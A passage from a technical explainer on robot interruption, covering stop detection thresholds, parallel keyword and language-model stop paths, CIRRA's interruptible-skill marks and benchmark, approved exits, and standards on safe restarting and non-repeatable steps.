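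The drawback is nuisance stops. If the cup robot picks up 100 sounds a day that each have a 3% chance of being "stop", it will halt 100 times, 97 of them unnecessarily. By the formula this is still worthwhile, because the 97 unnecessary halts carry a total penalty of 97, while missing the 3 real requests would carry a penalty of 150. But the owner may well switch off the detector after a week, and then every spoken stop fails. If the designer accounts for this risk by raising the penalty for an unnecessary halt to 5, the threshold becomes 5/55, or about 9%, and the robot ignores all 100 sounds, including the 3 real requests.

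The robot can avoid some of this trade-off by slowing down when it is unsure. Suppose slowing carries a penalty of 0.2 when nobody wanted a stop and 10 when somebody did, because a slow collision does less harm. If the penalties for a needless halt and a missed stop remain 1 and 50, the robot minimizes its expected penalty by carrying on when the probability that somebody wanted a stop is below about 0.5%, slowing down between 0.5% and 7.4%, and halting above that. The robot would slow down for each of the 100 doubtful sounds, which people may barely notice, and it would have more time to react if the user repeated the word.

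The harm from a false stop also depends on how the robot stops. Halting with the power on delays the cup robot by a few seconds, but a false stop that made a humanoid collapse next to a person might be as bad as a missed stop. If the two are equally bad, the threshold for stopping rises to 50%. An uncertain spoken "stop" should therefore trigger a controlled, powered halt, and only the button should trigger the emergency stop.

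The formula requires probabilities, and a detector's raw score may not be one. The designer can check this on recordings from real homes. About 2 in 100 of the sounds that the detector rates at 2% should be requests to stop. If 10 in 100 are, the robot will miss requests that it should obey under the formula.

### What a keyword detector misses

The best argument for using a language model is that people don't always say "stop". If a parent shouts "careful, the baby!", a keyword detector set to detect "stop", "no" and "wait" will miss it. A language model can infer from the sentence, and perhaps from the camera image, that the robot should halt. *VITA-E* gives a less urgent example, in which a user asks the robot not to clean the bedroom yet because the baby is sleeping.

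Adding more keywords helps only a little. "Baby" can't be a stop word in a home where people talk about the baby all day. The detector also has trouble with ordinary uses of its keywords, such as "don't stop" or "the bus stop". In the 2023 robot-arm system, users had to learn a list of commands, which is reasonable for an assembly worker but not for a visitor who has never seen the robot.

A slow stop can still prevent harm. If the robot moves the cup at 0.25 m/s toward the child from 3 m away, it takes 12 seconds to get there. The 5.3-second route through the language model would stop it after about 1.3 m. If the child is 1 m away, that stop would come too late. The language model is useful for hazards that develop slowly, but fast ones need a keyword or a button. A sensor that detects people should be able to stop the robot without a spoken command.

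How much the language model adds depends on how often people leave out the keywords. Suppose 80% of urgent requests contain a keyword and the detector catches 99% of those, or about 79% of all urgent requests. If a language model then catches 90% of what the detector misses, the total rises to about 98%. These figures are invented, and they assume that the two fail independently. In practice, loud music could defeat both, since both need to pick up the user's voice. Still, the example shows why a system with no language model may miss more stop requests than a slightly better detector could recover.

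### Combining the fast and slow paths

The cup robot can send the microphone's signal to the keyword detector and the speech recogniser at the same time, so that either the detector or the language model can set the stop latch. The model can add a stop that the detector missed, but it can't delay, block or clear one. The emergency button stays on its own circuit.

Suppose the user says "stop, not there, take it to the green table", which takes 3 seconds to say. The timeline assumes the detector needs 0.2 seconds after the first word and the language route takes the 5.3 seconds calculated above.

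| Time | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The user begins to speak | The recogniser receives the same sound |
| 0.4 s | The word "stop" ends | |
| 0.6 s | The detector sets the latch, and the robot starts braking | |
| 0.7 s | The robot is at rest | |
| 3.0 s | | The sentence ends |
| 8.3 s | | The request for the green table reaches the controller |

With the fast path, the cup travels about 17 cm after the user starts to speak. It would travel about 2.1 m with only the slow path. The language model takes just as long in both cases, but with the fast path the robot stands still for most of that time.

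The counter protocol labels each request with the number that was current when the user began to speak. In a sentence like this, the word "stop" raises the counter partway through, so the controller would reject the request about the green table as out of date. The front end should therefore split the sentence at the stop word and label the rest as a new request with the new number.

If the detector reacted to a voice on television, the language model may be able to recognize the mistake from the whole sentence. It can then have the robot ask whether to continue, but the latch should stay on until the user answers. Otherwise, a model that misread a real "stop" could cancel it a few seconds later.

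The detector can also crash without anyone noticing, because a crashed detector sends no stop requests, and neither does a working one in a quiet room. It should send the motion controller a regular signal, for example ten times a second, and the robot should halt if the signal is missing for half a second. The signal shows only that the program is running. Occasionally feeding a recorded "stop" into the detector while the robot is parked would also check that it still recognises the word, though not that the microphone works.

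The designer should test the paths' independence by deliberately causing faults. While the robot drives an empty cup across the room, a tester can freeze the language model, fill its request queue, use up the graphics processor's memory or disconnect the network, and then say "stop". The robot should take the same time to come to a standstill as it does without the fault. If it takes longer, the fast path still depends on something the test disturbed.

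## Choosing when to interrupt and how to change the task

A fast stop path can halt the robot almost at once, but that may be a bad moment to halt. If the cup robot is pouring a drink when its user says "stop" and the arm freezes, the cup stays tilted and the drink keeps running out until its surface falls below the rim.

Stopping at the wrong moment can cause problems in other tasks too. Two arms carrying a tray must slow down together, or the tray tips. A robot that halts while closing a drawer leaves it sticking out at shin height, where someone may walk into it. If a robot stops while holding a pan over a lit burner, the pan keeps heating.

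Interrupting a task is harder when the robot is given a new errand, because it also has to leave. A robot told to "stop" can keep its gripper closed around a cup, but if it is told to "go and answer the door", it has to finish with the cup or find somewhere to put it.

### Marking skills by when they can halt

*CIRRA*, a planning system from October 2026, gives each skill one of three marks. Its developers tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid with eight manipulation skills and walking.

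| Mark | When a new request can take effect | Skills | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| immediate | At once | Walking, putting a block into a basket, sorting items by colour | Halting leaves nothing in a hazardous position |
| safe_point | At the next safe point | Swapping items on two plates, putting a block into a drawer, sorting tools, stacking cubes | The skill passes through stable stages |
| uninterruptible | When the skill has finished | Inserting a ball into a hand-held can, hanging a roll of tape on a rack | An object is in a precarious position throughout |

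The software uses the state of the gripper and a count of completed stages to detect safe points while the skill runs. When stacking cubes, for example, the robot reaches a safe point each time it releases a cube.

How the current skill is marked determines how soon the robot may interrupt it. Suppose setting down a cup takes 6 seconds: 2 to reach over the table, 3 to lower the cup and 1 to let go. A new request arrives after 2.5 seconds. If the skill is marked immediate, the robot can stop straight away. If it has a safe point after each stage, the robot waits until the cup is on the table at 5 seconds. If it is uninterruptible, the robot waits until the skill finishes at 6 seconds.

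Some of the marks look doubtful outside the test. The drawer skill has a safe point once the drawer is open, which is fine at a test table but less so in a narrow hallway. Walking is marked as always immediate on the grounds that the robot can stop at any time, but Ding and colleagues note that this humanoid generally has to finish a step it has begun. The right mark also depends on what the robot is carrying.

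### Fitting the request into the plan

A common way to handle a new request is to give a language model the request and the current plan, then ask for a revised plan. The model may drop or reorder steps that have nothing to do with the request. *CIRRA* keeps all the existing steps in order and limits the model to smaller decisions:

1. The model checks that the request identifies one skill and one place. If it doesn't, the robot asks the user and offers a few possible meanings.
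2. The model splits the request into steps.
3. Fixed rules divide the existing plan into segments. Each segment starts with a trip to a place and contains everything the robot will do there.
4. For each new step, the rules search forward from the earliest permitted interruption for a segment at the right place. If the plan already includes the same step there, the robot doesn't repeat it.
5. The model checks whether the new step conflicts with anything in that segment. If it does, the search continues with later segments.
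6. If there is no conflict, the model scores every possible position within the segment, and the software chooses the best one.

Suppose the cup robot is driving to the blue table when its user says "wipe the blue table too". The matching segment contains the trip and one action, setting down the cup. The wiping step could go before or after that action. The model should put it after, because the robot has only one arm and needs to put the cup down before it can pick up a cloth.

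*CIRRA* calls this fusing the request into the plan. If no segment fits, the robot queues the request. If the request is urgent, the robot interrupts its task at the earliest permitted moment, carries out the request, then resumes the task.

None of these responses handles a command such as "take it to the green table instead". *CIRRA* never removes a step, so a robot carrying a cup would still have the trip to the blue table in its plan. To replace a goal, the robot needs another rule that identifies which steps the new goal makes obsolete, as in Chen and colleagues' humanoid system.

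### Results on the benchmark and the robot

The developers also wrote a benchmark of 120 text episodes set in a simulated home with eight rooms. Each episode freezes a task at the moment a new request arrives. The correct response is to fuse the request in 40 episodes, queue it in 47, ask a question in 21 and interrupt the task in 12. Many episodes come in pairs with similar wording but different correct responses. For example, a robot that is already wiping in the kitchen can fuse a request to wipe the stove top, but it should queue a request to wipe the bathroom mirror.

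| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| *CIRRA* | 74.2% |
| Language model picks one of the four responses directly | 59.2% |
| Best replanning baseline | 44.2% |
| Always queue the request | 39.2% |

Every method that used a language model used the same small one, with 8 billion parameters. The best replanning baseline did only 5 percentage points better than always queueing, so the 30-point lead over that baseline partly reflects how poorly the replanning methods suit the task. Some were designed for other purposes, such as recovering from errors or planning trips in advance. The developers acknowledge that when a method can output only a flat list of steps, their scoring counts some of its attempts to fuse a request as queueing.

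The direct choice is a more demanding comparison. With a 32-billion-parameter model, *CIRRA* reached 91.6% and the direct choice 87.5%, which cut *CIRRA*'s lead from 15 points to about 4. *CIRRA*'s rules may therefore help larger models less in choosing the response. But *CIRRA* also has to put the new steps in the right place in a schedule, which the direct choice doesn't produce. In the episodes that called for fusing, *CIRRA* produced a fully correct schedule 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the best replanning baseline. That baseline put the new steps in the right place 47.5% of the time, but most of those schedules contained a conflict or had the new steps in the wrong order.

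Most of *CIRRA*'s 31 errors began when the model turned the sentence into a structured request, a step it got exactly right in only 43 of the 120 episodes. *CIRRA* scored 100% when given perfect structured requests, but that score means less because the developers labelled the correct answers using the same principles they built into the software. Most of the errors led to an unnecessary question rather than a wrong action.

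The conflict check raised the score on waste-handling tasks from 55% to 95% by rejecting combinations that the robot must not carry together. But it lowered the score on fetching tasks from 75% to 45% because the small model also rejected valid deliveries of several items.

The developers then ran 125 trials on the G1, which worked at two tables. They gave the new instruction at a different stage in each trial, such as while the robot was walking or starting to grasp something. *CIRRA* interrupted at the correct moment in 100% of the trials, while no baseline averaged more than 51.6%.

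The comparison is weak evidence about the baselines' planning, because none of them accounted for the marks. They were right only when their timing happened to match. A fairer test would give them the same marks and make them wait in the same way.

The developers also marked the safe points in advance, and these marks defined the correct moment in each trial. The perfect score shows that the software can recognise a point marked as safe on a real robot and wait for it, but not that stopping there is safe. By the calculation used earlier for *VITA-E*, 125 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.4%.

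The results also exclude trials in which the robot failed to grasp an object. In a home, the moment when a cup has slipped halfway out of the gripper is one of the times when the timing of an interruption matters most. Software that uses the gripper's state to recognise a safe point could also get this case wrong.

### The limits of "uninterruptible"

A robot can often reasonably finish an uninterruptible skill before starting a new errand. If it is hanging up the tape when the user asks it to water the plants, finishing first delays the watering by a few seconds.

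The mark can't delay an emergency stop or a protective stop, so a designer has to assume that every skill will at some point halt at its worst moment. It helps to keep heavy or hot objects away from people throughout the skill.

*CIRRA*'s reason for marking the ball-and-can skill uninterruptible is that letting go would drop the can or the ball. But a robot can halt without letting go. In a category 2 stop, the motors stay on and both hands stay closed, so nothing falls. The robot just can't leave for another task yet. The single mark combines two decisions that a controller should make separately:

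| Moment | Can the robot freeze with its power on? | Can it leave for another task? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a level cup over bare floor | Yes | Yes, if the task doesn't need the hand |
| Ball halfway into the can | Yes | No |
| Drawer half closed | Yes, if nobody is likely to walk into it | Not until the drawer is closed |
| Cup tilted while pouring | No, the drink keeps running | Not until the cup is upright |

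When a person says "stop", the robot should follow the middle column. It can usually freeze and keep its grip, but when it can't, it should make only the short movement that removes the hazard.

The benchmark doesn't test this. Its 12 urgent requests are all new errands, such as checking a smoke alarm, turning off an overflowing bath or helping a grandfather who has slipped, and none is a bare command to halt. One request, "The garage door is closing on the car - stop it now!", would trigger a simple keyword detector and halt the robot when the user needs it to hurry.

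Under *CIRRA*'s rules, a robot hanging up a roll of tape would finish before going to check on the grandfather, even though the errand is urgent and dropping the tape would do almost no harm. The robot should instead put the tape down anywhere and go. To allow this, the skill's designer must have prepared a quick way to exit it.

### Approved exits and random-moment tests

In November 2026, Gill-Lakhowal proposed that industrial teams define an approved exit for a robot's actions, meaning the state the robot should reach if someone withdraws its permission partway through. Some exits may already exist. PackML defines ways to stop a machine, ISA-88 does the same for batch processes such as mixing chemicals, and many valves have a set position for when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to check which actions these cover.

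Losing permission differs from a fault or a hazard because the robot may be working perfectly and endangering nobody. If a user tells the cup robot to stay out of the kitchen while it is driving through, no safety sensor will react. The controller needs its own rule for what to do next:

| Stage | Possible exit for the cup robot |
|---|---|
| Driving with the cup | Brake gently and hold the cup level |
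| Pouring | Turn the cup upright, then hold it still |
| Cup standing on the table, gripper still closed | Open the gripper, raise the hand clear, then hold still |

Each exit needs a limit on time and distance, or the robot could end up finishing the task. Turning the cup upright might take half a second, compared with five seconds to finish the pour. The motion controller should also have the exit ready in advance, like the reserve braking manoeuvre in Thumm and Althoff's safety shield, so that the robot can leave the action safely even if the planner has crashed.

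Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* similarly argues that humanoids should slow down, reroute or pause according to the situation instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop. This makes sense because a humanoid may fall over without power. Humanoids still need an emergency stop, though, in case the software that judges the situation is at fault.

To test the exits, Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random timing can expose moments that the designer never thought of, but it takes many trials to find a short one. If a dangerous moment takes up a fraction *f* of an action, the chance of hitting it at least once in *n* trials is:

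*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If a dangerous moment lasts 0.2 seconds in a 20-second trip, *f* = 0.01. Twenty-five trials would have a 22% chance of hitting it, and a 95% chance would take 299 trials. It makes sense to run most of the random tests in simulation, with extra tests on the real robot timed around grasping, contact and release.

Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout the action. As with a cancelled goal in ROS 2, an acknowledgement from the software isn't enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software agents, whose work may still take effect after a cancellation is acknowledged.

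### Other ways to take in a new instruction

Hi Robot, a 2025 system, uses a vision-language model to break a complex request into small steps, which a second model carries out. According to *VITA-E*, a new instruction can change what the robot does only after the current step finishes. Pashangpour and colleagues report that the first model runs again as soon as the user makes a correction. These accounts can both be true if planning starts at once but the robot finishes its current step first.

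Waiting for the current step to end gives the robot a natural point to interrupt the task, but the delay depends on the length of the step. If driving to the table counts as one 8-second step, an instruction may have to wait that long while the cup travels 2 m. The end of a step isn't necessarily a safe point either, since "pick up the cup" ends with the cup in the air.

SwitchVLA takes the language instruction into account every time it generates new movements. If it did this four times a second, a new instruction would wait at most a quarter of a second, and the cup would travel about 6 cm in that time. *VITA-E*, which proposes a competing design, argues that this limits the size of the language model because the model has to run so often. A smaller model may react quickly but misunderstand more requests.

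A robot can react quickly and still change tasks unsafely. SwitchVLA also uses information about contact, which could help it treat an arm holding a cup differently from one still reaching for it.

Pashangpour and colleagues describe CoBot, a mobile service robot that handles interruptions through dialogue. The person first stops the robot, then talks to it. The software determines whether the person wants to know what the robot is doing, cancel its task, add a task to do immediately or schedule one for later, then updates the task list. Because the robot is already at rest during the conversation, a slow or mistaken interpretation does less harm. Stopping first suits a wheeled robot in a corridor but would work poorly for one pouring a drink.

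### Reversing recent movements

When *VITA-E*'s robot switches from one task to another, it first retraces its movements. The software stores each movement on a stack, then reverses them, most recent first, until the arm is back in its starting pose. If the arm has moved forward 20 cm and then down 10 cm, it goes up 10 cm and then back 20 cm. The advantage of this route is that the arm has just travelled it without hitting anything.

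That history is a good guide only if nothing relevant has changed. Reversal becomes unsafe when:

- **A person or object has entered the path.** Someone who sees the arm stop may reach into the space it has just left.
- **The robot has picked something up.** The inverse of closing the gripper is opening it, which could drop the cup in mid-air.
- **The robot is touching something.** An arm that has pushed a drawer shut can't pull it open without a grip on the handle, and backing out of a tight space may drag other objects along.
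- **The base has moved.** The arm can return to the same joint angles and still pass through a different part of the room.
- **The action can't be undone.** Retracing a pour won't put the drink back in the bottle, and it could move a wet cup over someone's papers.

The controller should retrace an arm movement only if the hand was empty, the arm touched nothing and the base stood still during that movement. It should also check the path for people, as it would for any new movement. Otherwise, it needs a new path from the arm's measured position. Retracing a 10-second reach at the same speed takes about 10 more seconds, which is a long wait if the new task is urgent.

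Undoing a task is different from reversing a motion. Pashangpour and colleagues describe another system that responds to a spoken correction by adding undo steps where necessary before it continues. If the robot has put a cup on the wrong table, the undo step is to pick it up again. The planner treats this as an ordinary action, so the robot can look for the cup, choose a clear path and detect whether someone has already taken it.

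*VITA-E* uses retraction to switch tasks but halts the robot on a stop request. This is the right division, because a person who says "stop" and then sees the arm start moving backwards has reason to think the robot has ignored them.

### Handing control to a person

Moving the robot is sometimes quicker than explaining what it should do. The user might steer it around a chair with a joystick or guide its arm by hand. The robot then gets movement commands from both the person and the planner, and its controller has to select which to follow.

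The robot should not follow movement commands from the planner and the person at the same time. If the planner commands 0.25 m/s forward, the person commands 0.25 m/s backward, and the two are added, the robot stands still. If the drivers obey whichever message arrived last, the robot jerks back and forth. One program should therefore rank the sources and pass on movements from only one at a time. In the counter protocol, the owner process can do this.

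| Source | Authority |
|---|---|
| Emergency and protective stops | Halt the robot whatever any other source requests |
| An ordinary "stop" from anyone | Halts the robot, including when a person is steering it |
| The person with direct control | Moves the robot and blocks the planner |
| The task planner | Moves the robot only when nobody has direct control |

Only one person should be able to steer the robot at a time, but anyone in the room should be able to stop it. If only the person holding the joystick could stop it, they could drive the cup towards a child whose parent is shouting "stop".

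The owner also needs a rule for a lost connection. Suppose the joystick sends 20 messages a second and the owner treats 0.3 seconds without one as a loss of control. If the joystick's battery died, a simple ranking would hand control to the next source on the list, the planner, which would drive the robot towards the blue table. The owner should set the stop latch instead, and do the same when the person deliberately lets go.

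Handing control to a person can make the arm jump. Suppose the person uses a handheld device whose position corresponds to a point 0.55 m in front of the robot, but the gripper is at 0.40 m. If the controller copies the device's position immediately, the gripper has to move 15 cm in one update. At 50 updates a second, that is 7.5 m/s, thirty times the cup's usual speed. A speed limit would slow the gripper, but it would still lunge forward even though the person hadn't moved.

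The controller can avoid this by copying changes in the device's position, not the position itself. If *h(t)* is the device's position at time *t* after the handover and *x(0)* is the gripper's position at the handover, the target is:

*x(t) = x(0) + h(t) − h(0)*

At the handover, the target is 0.40 + 0.55 − 0.55 = 0.40 m, so the arm stays where it is. If the person then moves the device forward by 2 cm, the target becomes 0.42 m. Control engineers call a switch that doesn't make the arm jump a bumpless transfer.

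Speed has to match as well. The simplest method is to stop the robot before the person takes over. If there is no time for that, the controller should start from the measured speed and limit how quickly that speed can change. With a limit of 1 m/s², going from 0.25 m/s forwards to 0.25 m/s backwards takes half a second.

During hand guiding, the motors have to hold up the arm and the cup while the person supplies only a light push. A 300-gram cup weighs about 3 newtons, so if the hand-guiding mode is set for an empty gripper, the arm sinks when the mode starts. If the person takes the cup out of the gripper and the software doesn't detect it, the motors push up with about 3 newtons too much force, and the arm rises. The hand-guiding mode should start with the motor forces already in use and update them when the load changes.

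When the person lets go, the planner's old path still begins where they took over, but the robot may now be a metre away and the cup may be on a shelf. If the owner raised the counter at the takeover, the drivers will reject every movement from that path, and the planner will have to make a new one from the robot's measured position.

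## Resuming and restarting safely

A stopped robot can start moving again when someone says "continue", releases an emergency button or clears a sensor. By then, people nearby may be used to it standing still, and some may have come closer because it stopped.

### Why a reset must not start the robot

Under ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, resetting a stop removes the block on motion and permits a restart but must never cause one. In the 2015 edition, excerpted by iTeh Standards, no start command may affect the stopped operations until a person deliberately resets the stop.

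When someone releases the cup robot's emergency button, the arm should stay still until it receives a separate command. Otherwise, it could hit the person releasing the button.

The standard also requires the machine's instructions to tell users to look for the reason for the stop before they release the button, according to the switch maker IDEC. Pilz adds that users may reset the stop only at the button that triggered it, once the hazard has gone. Someone who has to walk over to the robot may notice that the stop was made because a child is under the table. An app that cleared the stop from another room would remove this chance to check.

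A wrong software setting can let a robot restart when someone releases the emergency-stop button, without a separate start command. The manual for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, describes an emergency-stop function that can block a restart after the button is released. The machine builder has to plan this behaviour and may need to add a separate start step. If they choose an automatic reset while the motion controller still has an active command, releasing the button could be enough to move the arm.

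### Unexpected start-up

Under ISO 14118, the standard on preventing unexpected start-up, a start is unexpected if it results from a mistaken press of a start button, a control fault, the return of power after a cut, or an outside influence, such as gravity pulling an arm down when its brakes release. The standard's main remedy is to disconnect the machine from its energy supply and release or contain any stored energy.

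An emergency stop doesn't count as a measure against unexpected start-up, according to a note in the text that iTeh Standards reproduces.

In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama. A 20-year-old worker and three colleagues entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, and she died of her injuries. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cited the company for letting workers enter the station without first shutting off and securing its energy sources.

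If a sensor fault is keeping a machine still and the software resumes the task when the fault clears, a person can start the machine by repairing it. The cup robot has a milder version of this problem if it resumes as soon as someone moves a chair out of its way, because that person may still be bending over the chair.

### Who may restart the robot, and from where

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, a machine may start, restart after any stoppage or significantly change its operating conditions only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose (Annex III, section 1.2.3). The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A law on AI amended it in July 2026 without changing that date, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

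There are two exceptions, which apply only if no hazardous situation results. A person may restart the machine with a different control, and a machine in automatic mode may restart on its own. The cup robot could use the second exception to drive on once a chair no longer blocks its route, if its sensors detect nobody in the way. After a spoken "stop", the robot should still wait for the user before resuming, as with PackML's Hold.

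The Regulation exempts travel across the floor from its stopping rules but not from its starting rules. A single "continue" command that starts both the wheels and the arm must therefore meet the starting rules for both.

Either the operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to leave or prevent the start. For mobile machines, the warning requirement applies only to reversing.

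Voice commands make resuming safely harder because a microphone can pick up someone who can't see the robot. If the user shouts "continue" from the kitchen, a robot in the living room has to check the room itself or refuse.

The Regulation also allows a remote supervisor to start an autonomous mobile machine only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. "Indirectly" presumably includes a camera feed, but a camera on the robot's head may not show someone crouching behind its base.

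Restarting a robot should be restricted more tightly than stopping it. Suppose a parent stops a robot arm because a child has crawled under it, and a visitor on the sofa says "continue". The robot should accept that command only from the parent or from someone who has come over to look.

When several people work in the same danger zone in a factory, each can put their own padlock on the pressed emergency button, according to IDEC, which sells suitable switches. Nobody can then reset the button until every worker has removed their lock. The cup robot's software could similarly store each person's "stop" separately, so that if two people had stopped it, one "continue" would leave the other stop in force. The robot would also need a way to recover if one of those people went out, such as having another adult inspect it and release the stop at the robot.

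### What can change during a pause

At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person can cover 16 m in a ten-second pause. Someone who was in another room when the robot stopped could therefore be standing beside it when it restarts. Other changes are less visible:

| What changes | Example | Check before moving |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Someone pushes the table or puts a vase on the target spot | Locate the table and the free space again |
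| Grip | The cup slips, or someone takes it | Measure the gripper opening and the load, and look at the cup |
| Battery | Holding the arm up uses charge | Estimate the energy needed to finish and put the cup down |
| The user's intention | The drink has gone cold, or the guest has left | Ask if the pause was long |
| The robot's position estimate | Someone bumps the base and the wheels slip | Compare the view with walls and other fixed features |

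A robot that pauses with its motors powered keeps draining its battery. If holding the arm still and running the computers takes 100 watts, a half-hour pause uses 50 watt-hours, or 10% of a 500 watt-hour battery. A robot carrying a cup with just enough charge for the trip might then run out of power while still holding it up.

The effect of a small heading error grows with distance. If a bump turns the base by 2 degrees without the robot detecting it, a table 3 m away will appear about 10 cm from its expected place (3 m × sin 2° ≈ 0.105 m).

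The saved path can also go out of date even if nothing in the room changes. Some controllers store a path as a list of positions with times. If the clock keeps running while the cup robot stands still for ten seconds, the next target will be 2.5 m ahead at a planned speed of 0.25 m/s. The controller has to stop the clock when the robot stops, then recalculate the timing so that the robot starts again from zero speed.

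### The resume procedure

A robot can check for these changes in six steps:

1. **Confirm standstill.** The arm and wheels must be at rest according to their sensors, and the stop latch must still be on.
2. **Observe again.** The robot takes new camera images and sensor readings. Images from before the stop don't count, even if they are the latest ones in memory.
3. **Compare with the saved state.** The software calculates how far the cup, the table and the robot itself have moved since the halt, and compares each difference with a tolerance.
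4. **Test the skill's preconditions.** These are the facts that must hold for the next movement to work. To set down a cup, the gripper must be holding it upright, and the target spot must be free and within reach.
5. **Choose what to do.** The robot can continue with the old plan, make a new plan for the same goal, restart from an earlier point or abandon the task.
6. **Obtain a deliberate go-ahead.** A person who knows what the robot is about to do tells it to move.

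The fourth step matters even when the third shows no change. If the robot stopped because its gripper was losing hold of the cup, the scene may be unchanged but still unsafe for the robot to move in.

While paused, the robot can do the slow parts of preparing to resume, so the user doesn't have to wait for them after saying "continue". It then repeats the quick checks when the command arrives. If the resulting plan is the one the user expects, the robot can proceed without asking again. If the plan has changed, for example to use another table, the robot should explain the change and wait for the user's answer.

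The checks start to go out of date as soon as they finish. If the robot sets off 3 seconds after looking for people, someone could have walked 4.8 m in the meantime. The robot therefore has to look again as it starts moving and keep looking afterwards. Starting slowly also shortens the stopping distance. At 0.05 m/s, with a 0.1-second delay and braking at 0.5 m/s², the robot can stop within 0.75 cm.

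### When the target has moved 8 cm

Suppose the user says "stop" as the arm is about to lower the cup onto the blue table. During the pause, someone pushes the table 8 cm away from the robot. The saved position for the centre of the cup was 6 cm in from the table's near edge, so it is now 2 cm outside that edge. If the robot finished its old movement, the cup would fall to the floor.

The robot can calculate how much movement it could have tolerated. The cup's base has a radius of 3.5 cm, so the cup could shift 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 cm before overhanging the edge. Allowing 0.5 cm for camera error leaves a tolerance of 2 cm.

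Once the arm and wheels are confirmed to be at rest, the robot uses its cameras to find the table again. The target spot was 0.40 m in front of the robot and is now 0.48 m away, so the robot can't use the old path. But the gripper still holds the cup upright, the new spot is free, and the arm can reach the extra 8 cm. The robot can therefore keep the same goal, keep holding the cup, and plan a new path for the last part of the movement.

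| What the robot finds | Choice |
|---|---|
| The spot has moved 1 cm, and all preconditions hold | Continue with the old plan, starting from zero speed |
| The spot has moved 8 cm and is free and within reach | Plan a new path to the same table |
| Someone has put the cup back on the kitchen counter | Restart from the point before the robot picked it up |
| Someone has taken the table away | Abandon the task and ask where to put the cup |

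The robot should also check whether the table has really moved. If the wall behind it appears to have shifted by the same 8 cm, the error is probably in the robot's estimate of its own position. The arm can still aim for the table where the cameras now show it, but the base shouldn't drive until the software has corrected the estimate, because any furniture outside the cameras' view would be 8 cm from where the software places it.

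The user still wants the cup on the blue table, so "continue" is enough permission here. The robot can mention that the table has moved and then set the cup down.

*CIRRA* can pause a skill for a new request and then resume it, but the published method doesn't include a step for checking the scene before resuming. Such a check would fit at that point. In the simplest case, the robot itself may have changed the scene while handling the new request, for example by moving an object that the old task depends on.

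### Steps that must not happen twice

A restart is safe only if every step it repeats is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, or if the robot has undone that step first. Driving to a table is idempotent because a robot that is already there stays where it is, but pouring a drink is not, because a second pour spills over the table.

Suppose a robot is told to pour 200 ml of water into a cup that holds 250 ml, and the user stops it after 120 ml. If it restarts the pour, it adds another 200 ml, for a total of 320 ml, and 70 ml overflows. If it resumes, it pours only the remaining 80 ml, but it needs to know how much is already in the cup. It could weigh the cup, since 120 ml of water adds about 120 g.

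The usual records of an action don't include how much of it the robot has done. In the 2016 X-net, a restart puts the action back in Ready regardless of progress, which works for a trip but not for a pour. *CIRRA* labels each step pending, active or done, so a half-finished pour and one that had just begun would both be active.

A crash makes the problem worse because the software may lose track of whether the pour took place. If it writes "poured" to storage only at the end, a crash just before that moment leaves a full cup and a record of an empty one. It should therefore write one entry before it tilts the bottle and another when it has finished:

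| Record after a crash | What may be in the cup | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | Nothing from this pour | Begin the pour, after checking the cup |
| "Started" only | Anything from 0 to 200 ml | Weigh the cup or ask the user |
| "Started" and "finished" | The full 200 ml | Don't pour again |

In the case in the middle row, the robot must risk either repeating the step or leaving it undone. With a drink, it can take a measurement to find out whether the step was done. If it was handing someone a tablet, the person may already have swallowed it, so the robot should ask them rather than offer a second one.

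With saved points, a restart repeats fewer steps. If a drink-serving robot saves its progress after pouring, then after a later fault it only has to go back to the step of carrying the full cup. But returning the software to a point before the pour doesn't empty the cup. Each saved point therefore needs a list of conditions, such as "cup empty, bottle in gripper", and the robot may restart from that point only if they still hold.

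Undo steps can sometimes restore those conditions. After a pour, the robot would have to empty the cup into the sink and start over, which wastes a drink but returns the task to a known state. Cracking an egg or giving someone a tablet can't be undone, which is a reason for the robot to ask for confirmation before these actions as well as after an interruption.

### How a learned policy resumes

A vision-language-action model may not need a saved path, because it works from current camera images. If the table has moved 8 cm, the model may move to the table's new position, as long as the controller has discarded the old action chunk.

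The weakness of this approach is that the model may have no memory of what the robot has already done. If it receives only current images, it cannot distinguish two moments that look the same. For example, a tall, opaque mug may look identical to the robot's cameras whether it is empty or full of milk, with the bottle standing upright beside it. If the instruction is still "pour the milk", the model could pour again, or skip a pour that never took place.

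Giving the model a few past images helps only with short interruptions. Eight images taken at ten per second cover 0.8 seconds, so after a 30-second pause all eight show a motionless robot, and the model has no record of what happened before it. If people rarely paused in the training recordings, the model may also have learned that a motionless arm stays motionless, and it may fail to start moving again.

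The software could freeze the image history during the pause to keep the last images from before the stop. The next image might then differ abruptly from those, for example because a person has appeared, and the model may never have encountered such a jump in training either. A longer-lasting solution is for the task planner to record completed steps and give the model a narrower instruction. After the pour, that instruction would be "put the bottle down", which makes the model less likely to pour again.

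A model that stops reliably may still fail to resume its task. *VITA-E*, for example, doesn't report a success rate for continuing the same task after a pause. A team could test this directly by running the same task with and without pauses at random moments and comparing the success rates. If pauses cut the rate from 90% to 80%, the team would need about 200 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

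The test should also change something in the room during some pauses, because a robot that always resumes in an untouched room could pass by replaying its old movements.

### A test of interrupted web agents

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) measured how software agents carry on after an interruption, though it did not test robots. Language models were given 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a map, a shop and a forum. Partway through, the user sent a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or dropped a condition.

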